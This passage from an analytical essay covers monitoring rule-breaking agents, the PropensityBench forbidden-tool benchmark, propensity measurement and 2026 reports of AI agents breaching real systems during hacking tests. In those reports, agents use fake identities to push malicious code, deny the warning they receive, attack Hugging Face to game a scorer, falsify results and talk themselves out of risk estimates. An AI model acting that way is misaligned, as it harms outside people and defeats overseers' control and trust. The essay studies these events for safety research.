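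Agents that create their own excuses are also a problem. Criado and Such mention a driver who is allowed to overtake, but who by overtaking gets into a position where he can't avoid exceeding the speed limit. If being unable to comply always cancelled the violation, he could escape the speed limit by choosing the right moment to overtake. One could extend the test to ask whether he could have avoided getting into that position. In Sergot's example, this would sometimes count against m2, who chose to leave m1 and f1 alone, but never against f1, who was standing in the room when m2 left.

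It therefore seems best to keep the definition of a violation that refers only to conduct, and to record separately whether the agent could have complied. Under this definition, f1 violates her rule when m2 blocks the door, but she has a good excuse if she was trying to leave. The drawback is that "violation" no longer implies fault, so people who read the log without the explanation may blame f1 unfairly.

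Formal systems differ on whether to allow such cases. In Kulicki and colleagues' logic, it is obligatory both to do something and not to do it exactly when every transition from the current state is red. They leave open whether this can occur. Sergot doesn't assume that every green state has at least one green transition from it, but says a designer may want to check this. Huang and colleagues require every state to have at least one permitted joint action. If any individual failure makes the whole transition red, as in Sergot's example, all four rows of the table are red, so their definition would reject this set of rules.

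Their requirement guarantees that the group has a permitted joint action, but not that each member can bring one about. Suppose the only permitted joint action is for m2 to go left while the other two agents stay where they are. If m2 refuses to move, whatever f1 does will be part of a disallowed joint action.

A better remedy for f1 is to change her rule so that it tells her to go right only if no male agent needs the door. She would then comply by waiting while m2 went left, which would put all three in the left-hand room and end the forbidden arrangement in one step. Giving f1 priority would take longer, because her move would leave her alone with m2 on the right, and he would still have to follow the rule on the next step. The new rule still depends on m2, because if he never moves, f1 can wait for ever without breaking it and the klaxon will keep sounding.

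### Proving a breach that nobody saw

Other agents' actions can also help to prove a breach. In Criado and Such's example of three robots in six offices, a monitor watching some of the corridors saw Robot 1 move but missed two breaches of the ban on entering an occupied office. The monitor can still prove both, in different ways.

At the start, Robot 1 is in office *a*, Robot 2 in *d* and Robot 3 in *e*. From *e*, Robot 3 can move to *a*, *d* or *f*. In the next round, a camera records Robot 3 leaving *a*, so it must have moved there from *e* in the first round, when *a* counted as occupied. Criado and Such call this an *identified* violation, because the monitor can infer which forbidden move the robot made.

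Robot 2 is off camera in both rounds. But the only corridors out of *d* lead to *a* and *e*, and both offices were occupied at the start. Every robot in the model moves once per round, so Robot 2 must have entered one of those offices. This is a *discovered* violation. The monitor can deduce that the robot broke the rule but not how.

Criado and Such give two methods for finding such breaches. One searches for every combination of unseen moves that fits the observations and keeps only the moves that appear in all of them. It finds Robot 3's move but neither of the two that Robot 2 might have made. It also becomes impractical in large systems, because the number of combinations can grow exponentially. The other method checks, for each unseen robot separately, whether every move open to it was forbidden. This is much faster and also detects Robot 2's breach.

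In Criado and Such's worked example, the faster method lists Robot 2 as having moved to *e* when it went to *a*, but the conclusion that it broke the rule is still correct. If the possible breaches differ in seriousness, they suggest that a system that presumes innocence should assume the least serious one. They think that finding that an agent broke a rule could justify watching it more closely or banning it, even without the details of the breach.

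Proving that an agent kept a ban is harder than proving a breach. A single observed or reconstructed move can establish a breach, but under their definitions the monitor can confirm that nobody broke the ban only if it knows what every agent did. With duties, one observation can show that an agent performed the required action, but the monitor needs complete knowledge to show that nobody did. A monitor with only a few cameras therefore tends to prove breaches of bans and compliance with duties, however the agents behaved overall.

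The proof against Robot 2 also depends on an accurate list of its options. If robots were allowed to stay where they were for a round, Robot 2 could have remained in *d* without breaking the rule, and the proof would fail. It would also fail if there were an unmapped corridor to an empty office. The case against Robot 3 would still hold if robots could stay put, because the camera recorded it leaving an office it could reach only by moving.

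Criado and Such say that they are detecting violations, not deciding who is responsible for them. When an agent has only forbidden moves, they add, the norm may be badly designed. Robot 2's norm plainly is, at least if the robot did nothing wrong to get to *d*. A robot that respected the rule would also have had to break it in that round, so the breach is not evidence that Robot 2 disregards the rule. The clean record behind the locked ward door was likewise not evidence of respect for the rule there.

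Robot 3's breach is more informative, because office *f* was empty and it could have gone there.

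## Testing what language models would do if they had the means

Robot 3's breach was informative because the robot could make either a forbidden move or a permitted one. The record of a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, may be less informative. A model that has never broken into a computer network may be unwilling to do so, or it may lack the skill or the access, and its record would look the same in either case.

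A capability test shows whether a model has a dangerous skill, unless the model is hiding what it can do, but not whether the model would use that skill. A model that has broken no rules only because it lacks the skill may break them later, because developers can give it new abilities through training or new tools, just as someone could fit wheels to a hospital robot that had none.

Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) removed this obstacle in *PropensityBench* by giving models simulated tools that appeared to provide the means. They forbade the use of some tools and recorded which models used the forbidden ones anyway.

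### A forbidden tool that works and a safe one that fails

Each of the 979 scenarios gives a model a job in an invented workplace, a task, and several tools, which are functions it can call. (Developers call a model that acts through tools an agent.) The instructions say that two of the tools can complete the task. One is safe, and the other relies on a dangerous capability. The instructions warn the model against the dangerous tool by name and describe the harm it would do. In one cybersecurity scenario, the forbidden tool gets at log files by forcing higher access rights. The other subject areas are biological security, chemical security and "self-proliferation", which includes an agent copying itself, gathering computing resources and resisting shutdown.

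The safe tool returns an error every time, and the model learns that the fault lies in the system behind the tool, not in how it made the call. The model can keep trying, refuse to go on, or use the forbidden tool. In the hospital, this would be like propping open the ward door and blocking every other corridor.

If the model has not used the forbidden tool within 12 turns, or gives up sooner, it receives a message urging it to finish the task. It can receive up to 12 of these messages, each more pressing than the last, with up to 12 turns after each. The messages also come from increasingly senior sources, from automated notices up to executives and board members. Sehwag and colleagues ran every scenario separately under each of six kinds of pressure, for a total of 5,874 test cases.

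| Kind of pressure | At its mildest | At its most severe |
|---|---|---|
| Time | The deadline is over six months away | The deadline is less than an hour away |
| Money | Revenue is slightly down | The company is close to bankruptcy |
| Self-preservation | There are rumours of replacing the agent | Replacement is imminent |
| Power | Success brings influence over the task | Success brings influence over almost the whole organisation |
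| Resources | Nearly all processing power is available | Less than 1% is left |
| Oversight | People review most of the agent's actions | People review only catastrophes |

A run ends when the model calls the forbidden tool or the messages run out. A model's score is the percentage of runs in which it called the tool, with the four domains weighted equally.

### How twelve models scored

The last column of the table gives the score when the forbidden tool had a harmless-sounding name but did the same thing.

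| Model | Before any pressure | By the end of the pressure | By the end, with a harmless name |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 4.9% | 22.9% | 48.5% |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 15.6% | 33.2% | 50.8% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.9% | 55.4% | 61.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.6% | 66.5% | 83.7% |
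| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.5% | 68.0% | 74.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 57.8% | 75.2% | 80.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Average | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

These models came out in 2024 and 2025, and their makers have since released newer ones, so the figures are weak evidence about the systems people use now. The figures still show what such a test can reveal.

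Before any pressure, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o all scored about 4% or 5%. By the end, they scored 12%, 78% and 46% respectively. Testing them only without pressure would have given no reason to trust one more than another.

The pressure also makes a clean run more informative. Suppose an inspector thinks an unlabelled model is equally likely to be o3 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the model completes one scenario without using the forbidden tool. The chance that it is o3 rises from 50% to about 61% if she sent no pressure messages, and to about 81% if she sent all 12.

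A model can score high even if it gives the ban some weight. A model that gave the ban no weight and wanted to finish its task would presumably use the forbidden tool as soon as the safe one failed. Eight of the twelve models did this in fewer than 16% of runs, which suggests that they gave the ban some weight, although some may have given up on the task. In the earlier inequality, the messages then increased *g* until it exceeded *w*. These models resemble the driver with the bleeding passenger more than the robot that ignores its ban, though a falling market share justifies breaking a rule much less than a medical emergency does.

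Sehwag and colleagues also asked the models whether they were allowed to use the forbidden tools, and the models answered no in over 99% of scenarios. Questions about right and wrong, like those in the Peterborough study, would therefore have shown almost no differences between the models.

### More pressure, or more chances

The score before pressure covers one stage of up to 12 turns, but the final score covers 13 such stages. The extra chances to use the forbidden tool could alone raise a model's score under pressure, just as the hospital robot's 12% chance of a breach on one trip became 72% over ten.

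GPT-4o shows how large this effect could be. If it had a constant 4.7% chance of using the tool at each stage, its final score would be

1 − 0.953¹³ ≈ 0.47,

or about 47%, very close to the 46% it actually scored. Its failures were not spread quite evenly, since 22% of them came after the first message, but they did not become clearly more frequent as the later messages grew more severe.

Extra chances cannot fully explain the scores. The same calculation predicts about 39% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, half its actual score, so the messages must have affected it in some other way. For o3 it predicts 25%, far above the actual 10.5%, probably because o3 used the forbidden tool readily in a few scenarios and almost never in the rest, so repeating a scenario added little. Sending some models 12 neutral reminders instead would help separate the effect of pressure from the effect of being asked again.

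On average across the models, 58% of the failures occurred by the end of the stage that followed the first and mildest message. Sehwag and colleagues conclude that safe behaviour often collapses as soon as pressure begins. The result could also mean that many models turn to the forbidden tool whenever someone tells them to continue after the safe one has failed.

### Whether more capable models are safer

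Sehwag and colleagues compared each model's final score with its rating on LMArena, a public ranking of general ability. They report a correlation of about 0.10 and conclude that capability and propensity are largely separate. They describe more capable models as slightly safer in the text but slightly less safe in the caption of their graph.

Twelve models are too few to give either reading much support. The 95% confidence interval around the correlation of 0.10 runs from roughly −0.5 to 0.6, so the data are compatible with a fairly strong relationship in either direction. The ranking also measures general ability rather than skill at the dangerous acts in the scenarios. Still, a high ranking does not guarantee a good score, since Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the most capable models and had the worst score.

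The design only partly separates capability from propensity. The forbidden tool needs no input, but to use the safe one properly, a model must first gather information with several other tools. A weak model might find this difficult and use the forbidden tool because it is easier. This probably did not happen often, because every model that used the forbidden tool had first tried the safe one, with averages ranging from 1.5 to 4.8 attempts across models.

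### Whether the models took the tools to be real

A model that calls a simulated tool is in a similar position to Shivpuri, whose conviction depended on his belief that his harmless packets contained drugs. The call is evidence against the model only if the model treated the tool as real, and not if it had worked out that the tool was simulated.

Recognising a test can also make a model behave better than it otherwise would. The model might avoid the forbidden tool because it has learned that tests reward this, then use a real one later. An inspector would then make the same mistake as with the robot whose supervisory program loaded the ban whenever the robot turned towards the ward. Test recognition could therefore make a score too high or too low, and the score does not show which, because it records only whether the model made the call.

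Sehwag and colleagues also pressured agents with messages saying that people were reviewing fewer of their actions and were less likely to catch them. They call this "evaluation awareness", a misleading name because it does not test whether the model suspects an experiment. On average, these messages had about the same effect as the other kinds of pressure. GPT-4o used the forbidden tool in 55% of runs when told that oversight was fading, compared with 36% when told that its own survival was at stake, while o3 used it least when told that oversight was fading.

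The explanations that models gave for using the tool provide some indirect evidence. Sehwag and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro sort these explanations into categories. The models most often argued that the task required using the tool, and many cited the pressure or claimed that the benefits outweighed the risks. One would expect such arguments from a model that took the situation seriously, but a model playing along with a story could write the same sentences.

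To make the scenarios believable, Sehwag and colleagues had 54 reviewers from 13 countries check them, and removed those the reviewers found incoherent. This helps with realism, but a scenario that convinces a chemist can still contain patterns that a model recognises from other tests. Sehwag and colleagues accept that simulated tools are a limitation and suggest using real ones in a sealed-off computer environment. They also propose tracking successive versions of a model, partly to find out whether better scores reflect a real change or only "better avoidance of specific test patterns".

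The safe tool's constant failure may also make the test unrealistic, since most workplace software works most of the time and an agent whose safe tool worked would seldom need the forbidden one. The scores therefore estimate what a model does when obeying the rule means failing at its task. To predict breaches in an ordinary office, we would also need to know how often that happens, just as we would need to know how often the hospital robot's quickest route runs through the ward.

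### The same tool with a harmless name

Changing the forbidden tool's name raised the average score from 47% to 64% and nearly quadrupled o4-mini's score. In both versions the instructions named the tool, warned against it and described the same harm, so a model relying on the description would have had little reason to act differently. Sehwag and colleagues conclude that many models respond more to alarming words than to consequences, a pattern they call "shallow alignment".

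A more charitable reading is that the models may have taken a mild name as a sign that the tool was mild. People do this too, sometimes reasonably, but here it meant discounting an explicit warning. On either reading, the choice of name affects how the models compare. O4-mini looks about twice as safe as o3-mini when the names are alarming, but less safe when they are harmless.

The subject matter also affects the comparison. o4-mini scored 4% in the biological scenarios and 31% in the cybersecurity ones. But when Sehwag and colleagues repeated the whole test three times, most models' overall scores varied by about one percentage point or less. Each score therefore seems to measure conduct in this set of scenarios reliably, though it is less clear that it measures a general disposition to use forbidden tools.

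### When a tendency can be too strong or too weak

In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) object to summing up a tendency in one rate because the rate depends on the mix of situations in the test. Similarly, a class that has learned nothing more can get a higher average mark if the teacher sets easier questions. Psychologists deal with this by estimating the difficulty of each question along with the ability of each pupil, and Romero-Alvarado and colleagues adapt that method to tendencies.

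In a common version of the psychologists' method, the chance of a right answer is

*P* = σ(*a*(θ − *b*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*x*)).

Here θ is the pupil's ability, *b* is the difficulty of the question, and *a* controls how sharply the chance of a correct answer rises with ability. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. More ability always raises the chance, because being better at arithmetic doesn't make a pupil more likely to get a sum wrong.

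A propensity can be too strong as well as too weak. An investor who loves risk will buy lottery tickets, and one who hates it will keep her savings under the mattress. Respect for rules may work this way too, because an agent with too little of it breaks rules for convenience, and one with too much obeys the speed limit while its passenger bleeds to death. So Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give each question a lower limit *L* and an upper limit *U*, and multiply two curves:

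*P* = *A* × σ(*a*′(θ − *L*)) × σ(*a*′(*U* − θ)).

The first curve is low when the propensity θ is far below *L*, and the second is low when θ is far above *U*. If *U* is infinite, no propensity is too high, so the second curve is always 1 and the formula reduces to the one for ability.

The other two terms are corrections. Let *r* be half the distance between the limits. Then

*a*′ = *a* + *e*^(1/*r*) − 1 and *A* = 1 / σ(*a*′*r*)².

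They make the chance of success exactly 1 halfway between the limits and roughly 50% at each limit. Without them, if *a* is 1 and the limits are one unit apart, even a model in the middle would succeed just 39% of the time. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues explain why this would be wrong, using the example of a model that must choose the pot with more money. If a red pot holds $100 and a blue one $101, a slight preference for red is enough to make the model choose wrongly. If the blue pot holds $200, only a strong preference would do so. But a model with no such preference should get both right, however narrow the limits.

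### One question worked through

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues illustrate the curve with a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. On average these are worth $10, $15 and $5, so the second is best. The propensity in this example is risk aversion, and the limits are −3 and 1.

With *a* = 1, *r* is 2, which makes *a*′ about 1.65 and *A* about 1.075. For a model with no leaning either way, θ is 0, and the chance of choosing the $30 gamble is

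1.075 × σ(1.65 × 3) × σ(1.65 × 1) ≈ 1.075 × 0.993 × 0.839 ≈ 0.90.

| Risk aversion θ | Chance of the best choice | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 17% | Gambling on the $500 |
| −3 | 54% | Gambling on the $500 |
| −1 | 100% | None |
| 0 | 90% | Taking the certain $10 |
| 1 | 54% | Taking the certain $10 |
| 2 | 17% | Taking the certain $10 |

A model with no leaning should choose by average value alone and so always choose correctly, but the formula gives it 90% and gives 100% only to a slightly risk-seeking model. This happens because the curve always peaks midway between the limits, even when the midpoint is not zero. The effect is small here, but it is a reason not to read too much into a small difference between two estimates of θ.

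The estimate of a model's θ is the value that makes its actual answers most probable. Suppose a model gets this question right but gets another, with limits of −1 and 3, wrong. If its θ is 0, it had a 90% chance of getting each one right, so the probability of this result is 0.90 × 0.10, or about 9%. If its θ is −2, it had a 90% chance on the first question but only 17% on the second, so the probability is 0.90 × 0.83, or about 74%. The answers are therefore about eight times as probable with a θ of −2 as with a θ of 0. Two questions are far too few in practice, and Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used about 250 for each propensity. They had GPT-4.1 set the limits by applying a written scale from −3 to 3.

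### What a prompt does to the estimate

They tested 12 models on four propensities: risk aversion, extraversion, a preference for red over blue, and "ultracrepidarianism", the tendency to answer questions beyond one's knowledge. None of these is a tendency to break rules. Each model answered once without special instructions and then under seven prompts that told it how far to lean one way or the other, on a scale from −3 to 3.

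The estimates generally moved as the prompts directed. In 37 of the 48 combinations of model and propensity, the correlation between the level in the prompt and the estimated level was at least 0.9. There were exceptions, such as the model Nemo, which hardly responded to prompts about extraversion. The method also failed once, when it estimated o1's level of ultracrepidarianism at −13.68 with a margin of error of about 393, so wide that the answers effectively could not determine a value.

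The movement suggests that the method measures something real, but makes it harder to say that a model *has* a particular propensity. Lewis's account of dispositions holds an agent's inner make-up fixed, and prompts do not change the model's trained weights. One could therefore say that the model has a single complicated disposition, to be cautious under one prompt and reckless under another. One could also count the prompt as part of the agent, so that each company that writes its own prompt deploys an agent with its own propensities. The choice makes little practical difference as long as any report of a propensity includes the prompt. An estimate from the bare model may not describe the agent that a company builds from it.

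### Whether propensities improve prediction

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues then trained programs to predict which questions a model would get right. They gave some programs only how much each question demanded of 18 capabilities, and gave others the limits each question set on propensities as well. They scored the programs on the same scale as the Peterborough crime model, where guessing scores 0.5.

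On 360 questions, half of which the accompanying text did not answer, adding ultracrepidarianism raised the average score from about 0.68 to 0.69. This test favoured finding a gain, because a model that answers beyond its knowledge will fail the unanswerable half. On six sets of questions not designed around a propensity, the gain was negligible when the programs had trained on questions from the same sets. When they predicted results on a set they had never seen, the average gain was 0.019, and the score rose for 10 of the 12 models. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues report that this gain is statistically significant (*p* = 0.007), but all 12 models answered the same questions, so their results are not fully independent.

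The improvement is real but small. It may be larger for agents that work on long tasks or deal with other people, where temperament can matter more. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues expect this but have not yet tested it.

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, October 2026) extends the method from four propensities to 28. It takes them from psychology and related fields and groups them into survival, needs, personality, influence and values. Several might be relevant to rule-breaking, including conformity, need for power and Machiavellianism. Each propensity has a written scale and a set of questions, 8,376 in total, which GPT-4o wrote. Romero and colleagues have not yet used the battery to estimate any system's propensities.

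Romero-Alvarado and colleagues checked whether a second model, GPT-5.1, could recover the limits that each question was meant to have. It gave exactly the intended limits for 30.5% of the questions and came within one level at both ends for 83.2%. Agreement was worst for questions meant to separate a neutral model from a slightly biased one, where fewer than one in ten matched exactly. These questions matter most between −1 and 1, the range that contained 42 of the 48 estimates made without special prompts. There are also only 48 questions on conformity, compared with 420 for many of the other propensities. The researchers acknowledge that agreement between two language models does not prove that the limits are right, and they leave agents, and the stability of propensities over a conversation, to future work.

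### Attempts that the system blocks

Agents sometimes try to do things that the system will not let them do. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) collects 596 records of agents carrying out tasks, to test whether an auditor can find the steps where an agent went dangerously wrong without anyone attacking or misleading it. A step violates the "capability constraint" if the agent relies on a tool, function or permission that it does not have. In the paper's example, an agent tries to edit a shared document although its account can only read it.

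This failed edit is the nearest counterpart to the burglar whose jemmy is too weak for the window. The document is unchanged, so the attempt appears in the log but not in a record of changes. Unlike the burglar, this agent may have done nothing forbidden, because its user had asked for the edit and it misjudged what its account allowed.

In criminal law, a failed attempt must be both forbidden and blocked. The category does not pick out such acts, because each risky step gets only one label and auditors first ask whether the user authorised the action. Suppose a user tells an agent to leave a document alone, and the agent tries to edit it from a read-only account. Under Wang and colleagues' rules, this would count as a "goal" violation, as would an unauthorised edit that succeeded. To find the agents that tried to break a rule and could not, one would have to search the goal violations for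 steps that the system blocked.

Such a search would be worthwhile because a refused request can reveal a disposition that the refusal otherwise hides, as a log of the vibrating pedal might have done for British drivers. But it would be hard to automate. GPT-5.5 correctly labelled only 26% of the capability violations and missed 46% altogether, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did only slightly better. On a score out of 100 for finding the right step and naming the right kind of error, trained people averaged about 82 and the best model about 46.

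The collection does not show how often agents make forbidden attempts, because Wang and colleagues made 400 of the 430 risky records by planting errors in safe ones and rebuilt the other 30 from patterns their organisation had found in audits of office agents. Estimating the rate would require logs of agents doing real work, including the requests that the system turned down.

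## AI agents on live networks in 2026: when tests led to real breaches

In the summer of 2026, three organisations disclosed that AI agents had acted against real companies or people during tests of hacking skill. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, had deliberately given its agents internet access. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had told its agents they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. OpenAI had meant to keep its agents apart, but they found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

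These agents could do real damage, whereas the forbidden tools in PropensityBench were simulated. The agents also ran without cyber classifiers, the filters developers use to block requests and actions that look like hacking. Testers switch these off because a filter that stops an agent at the first step would prevent them from seeing how skilled it is.

### The code that a maintainer refused

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve challenges on simulated networks, such as finding a protected piece of data. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions on the live internet that AISI had not approved. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs (3%). The other five models took none in their 44 runs.

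These runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse accounts it had set up, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions also came from one agent's sustained effort, so the 21% is an unreliable estimate of what Mythos 5 would do in a fresh run.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a real open-source project. It created fake identities to vouch for the code and pressed one of the project's maintainers to accept it. The maintainer refused and the attempt failed, but the agent had already broken other rules. GitHub, which hosts the project, confirmed that some of the agents' actions violated its terms of service.

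It is less clear that the agent disregarded an instruction from AISI. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people or use the internet in this way, because AISI did not think models that developers had trained to behave well needed such instructions. Errors in some prompts also led agents to believe, wrongly, that no solution existed within the intended bounds. These errors can't be the whole explanation, because in other runs agents went out of bounds even though they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly.

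The agent may also have been mistaken about the facts. AISI's technical report, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), says the agent appears to have wrongly believed that the project was connected to its task. If it took the maintainer for a character in the exercise, its case resembles that of Mina, who danced in the library annexe because of a false sign. When a member of the public warned that the code was malicious, the agent denied it and timed a second fake reviewer's support to look independent. This deception could mean that the agent knew it was doing wrong, but an agent that thought it was playing a game against fictional people would have had the same reason to fool them. AISI says it cannot yet be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real.

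The episode ended on 28 July, when unusual network traffic set off a security alarm and AISI stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI has found no resulting harm, but it says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance. The agent had the means and opportunity to attempt the breach, and would have succeeded if the maintainer had been more trusting.

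### Real companies mistaken for targets

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems in three incidents. Anthropic (2026) later published a fuller assessment and added a fourth incident, from January, which it has not yet examined as closely. In each incident, a model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional company's computer. The prompts falsely stated that the model had no internet access and did not specify which systems were in scope. These models, unlike AISI's agents, therefore had a reason to treat whatever they reached as part of the exercise.

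Anthropic investigated the first three incidents by restarting the models from points in the original record, changing the evidence they saw and observing what they did next.

| Model | What it took its target to be | What it did | What made it hold back in the replays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Part of a simulated internet | Published harmful code, which 15 outside systems installed, and entered a company's live database | A plain statement that the server was real |
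| An internal research model | A practice target for other competitors | Broke into the systems of unrelated organisations | A statement, inserted into its reasoning, that the target was real |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company that belonged to the exercise | Copied user data in bulk and deleted records | Clues that nobody had authorised the attack |

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures than to misconduct by the models, because they kept describing the internet as simulated in their written reasoning. It has since said that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said they were. It now thinks the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and that they were reckless about harm.

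The case for this is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident, without context, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its steps.

Belief in a simulation does not seem to be what allowed Mythos 5 to act. Anthropic tested this by replaying the point where the model was about to commit to its plan, with added signs that the network was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%.

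The model still appears to have given some weight to the ban on attacking real systems. When Anthropic inserted a line stating that the server was on the public internet, Mythos 5 never continued with its original method, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. An agent that gave the ban no weight would have had no reason to change course.

If an agent thinks there is a chance *q* that the rule applies, the earlier inequality becomes *g* > *q* × *w*, and the agent should go ahead only when it holds. With a gain of 10 and a weight of 100 on the rule, the agent may proceed if it thinks the chance is below 10%. It can therefore go ahead either because it cares little about the rule or because it has persuaded itself that *q* is low. In one replay, Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When Anthropic asked why it was proceeding at all,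 it lowered the figure to 1–2% or less without new evidence.

This was fairly typical. When Mythos 5 admitted some possibility of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, the model withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. A sincere belief that no harm was possible would not excuse the model, just as disbelieving the ingredients list did not excuse the teacher with the peanuts.

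Anthropic found no sign that the model knew its reasoning was misleading, so it is unclear whether the belief was sincere. Another weakness of the replays is that the model inherited a record in which it had already been misbehaving, which may have made it more likely to continue. In another test, a reminder that only the named systems were in scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it was the last thing the model had read, but in only 40% when it came three steps earlier, a much faster loss of restraint than that of the diplomats in New York, which took months.

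The internal research model behaved better in one respect. It spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, wrongly concluded that it was not, and later stopped its attack when it recognised a real company's name. This is limited evidence that it would not knowingly attack a real target, because when Anthropic replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. Anthropic notes that a model with a small chance of stopping at each step may still be likely to stop eventually if those chances are fairly independent. If they are not, it could continue indefinitely.

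The same model had lost access to its assigned target partway through the exercise because the machine was set to shut down after 24 hours. In a replay, Anthropic told the model that it could abandon a broken exercise without penalty, and it quit every time within four turns of discovering the shutdown. The offer lowered *g* by improving the best permitted alternative, without making the model more respectful of other people's computers.

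Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that the company was real but wrongly assumed it had permission to attack, because the company shared the fictional target's name and was reachable from the exercise. In the replays, clues that the attack was unauthorised made the model much less likely to proceed. Permission therefore seems to have influenced its decisions, but it hardly ever checked whether it had any.

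### Why so many agents joined the Hugging Face attack

Such confusion does not explain the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI gave two researchers from METR, an organisation that studies the risks of AI systems, and one from Redwood Research six days to examine the agents' messages and reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports strong evidence that agents often recognised their conduct as unintended. One agent reasoned that "the user only authorizes target server, not HF infra", meaning Hugging Face's systems. The researchers found no agent that concluded the attack was part of its task, but to save time they checked this only in samples of 10 to 30 records.

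OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking exercises on 8 July. Each agent was told to use one specified weakness in its target program and warned that any other approach would fail. The designers estimated that about 30–40% of the exercises were impossible. The agents all got software from the same internal store, and some discovered that they could leave messages for one another there. About 1,200 agents used this message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

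Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers without solving the exercises. They had read a paper about the exercises and concluded that the scoring program would check how they got their answers, so they did not just submit them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly hoping to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI had not set up this check, so the agents could have cheated without attacking Hugging Face.

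These agents also acted on a false belief, but it was about the scoring, not the rule or the target. They were already cheating, and their mistake about enforcement gave them a reason to commit a much more serious breach. A mistake about enforcement had the opposite effect in New York, where newly arrived diplomats who wrongly expected to pay their fines had a reason to park legally.

About 500 of the 1,200 agents did not take part. The attack did not get going until 11 July, and many of the 1,200 were not running then. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before it started, over 90% joined, so at most about 50 of the agents that stayed out came from this group. Most of the others probably lacked the opportunity to join, so their absence is not good evidence that they had scruples.

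A few agents held back. One called another agent's actions malicious and decided to avoid them. Another refrained from rebooting or deleting Hugging Face's machines on ethical grounds but kept using its stolen access. The agents also considered emailing a real researcher to ask for a private dataset but decided against it for ethical reasons. This suggests that the agents did not ignore every rule, and that some were more reluctant to deceive a person than to break into a company's servers.

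Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, but had no time to check its work carefully. It classed 97 as interested in the scoring program, 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records, 25 as following another agent's assignment, and 21 as wanting to help their peers. One researcher noted that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, so some may have taken messages from other agents as instructions. Those agents might have given rules considerable weight but followed the wrong ones.

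Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at once, including all 11 that an AI analysis had identified as the attack's main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but suspect that some outside process shut them down. Hugging Face ended the breach on 13 July by locking out the remaining agents, but the agents had already got into private databases and code. One agent mistook the lockout for an overloaded service and planned to wait until it recovered. Its access record after the lockout would not be enough to distinguish it from an agent that had decided to abandon the attack.

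The records are not fully reliable, because agents had looked for ways to falsify them. About 7% of the transcripts contain faked results, although all those that the researchers found were small and obvious tests. There was also far too much material for the researchers to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading. In the case of the three robots, the monitor missed some of their moves, but no robot had tampered with the monitor's footage.

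### What a test without safeguards says about ordinary use

Agents went out of bounds in about 8% of AISI's runs. That rate cannot be assumed to hold for ordinary sessions with these models, because users seldom ask a model to hack anything and released models normally have their filters on. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

A filter is part of an agent's circumstances and, like the limiter on a lorry, can mask a disposition. Tests without filters therefore give a better measure of the model's disposition, though users should expect breaches at closer to the rate measured with filters.

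It is tempting to convert one rate into the other by multiplying. Suppose agents try something forbidden in 8% of runs and a filter stops 95% of attempts. If each agent tries only once, about 0.4% of runs end in a breach. But if the agents that try are willing to make five attempts, and each has an independent 5% chance of getting through, the figure rises to

0.08 × (1 − 0.95⁵) ≈ 0.018,

or 1.8%. If the filter always misses the same few kinds of attack, repeating a blocked attack adds nothing, but an agent that finds one of the gaps can use it every time. So the conversion depends on what an agent does after the filter blocks it, which a test without filters cannot show.

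Anthropic checked whether its safeguards would have blocked the three incidents it studied closely. The cyber classifiers on one of its released models would have blocked all three, and another filter, which blocks dangerous autonomous actions, would have blocked two. A blocked model might still have looked for another route, though. Wijk and colleagues think OpenAI's classifiers would probably have blocked many of the actions against Hugging Face, but they did not test this.

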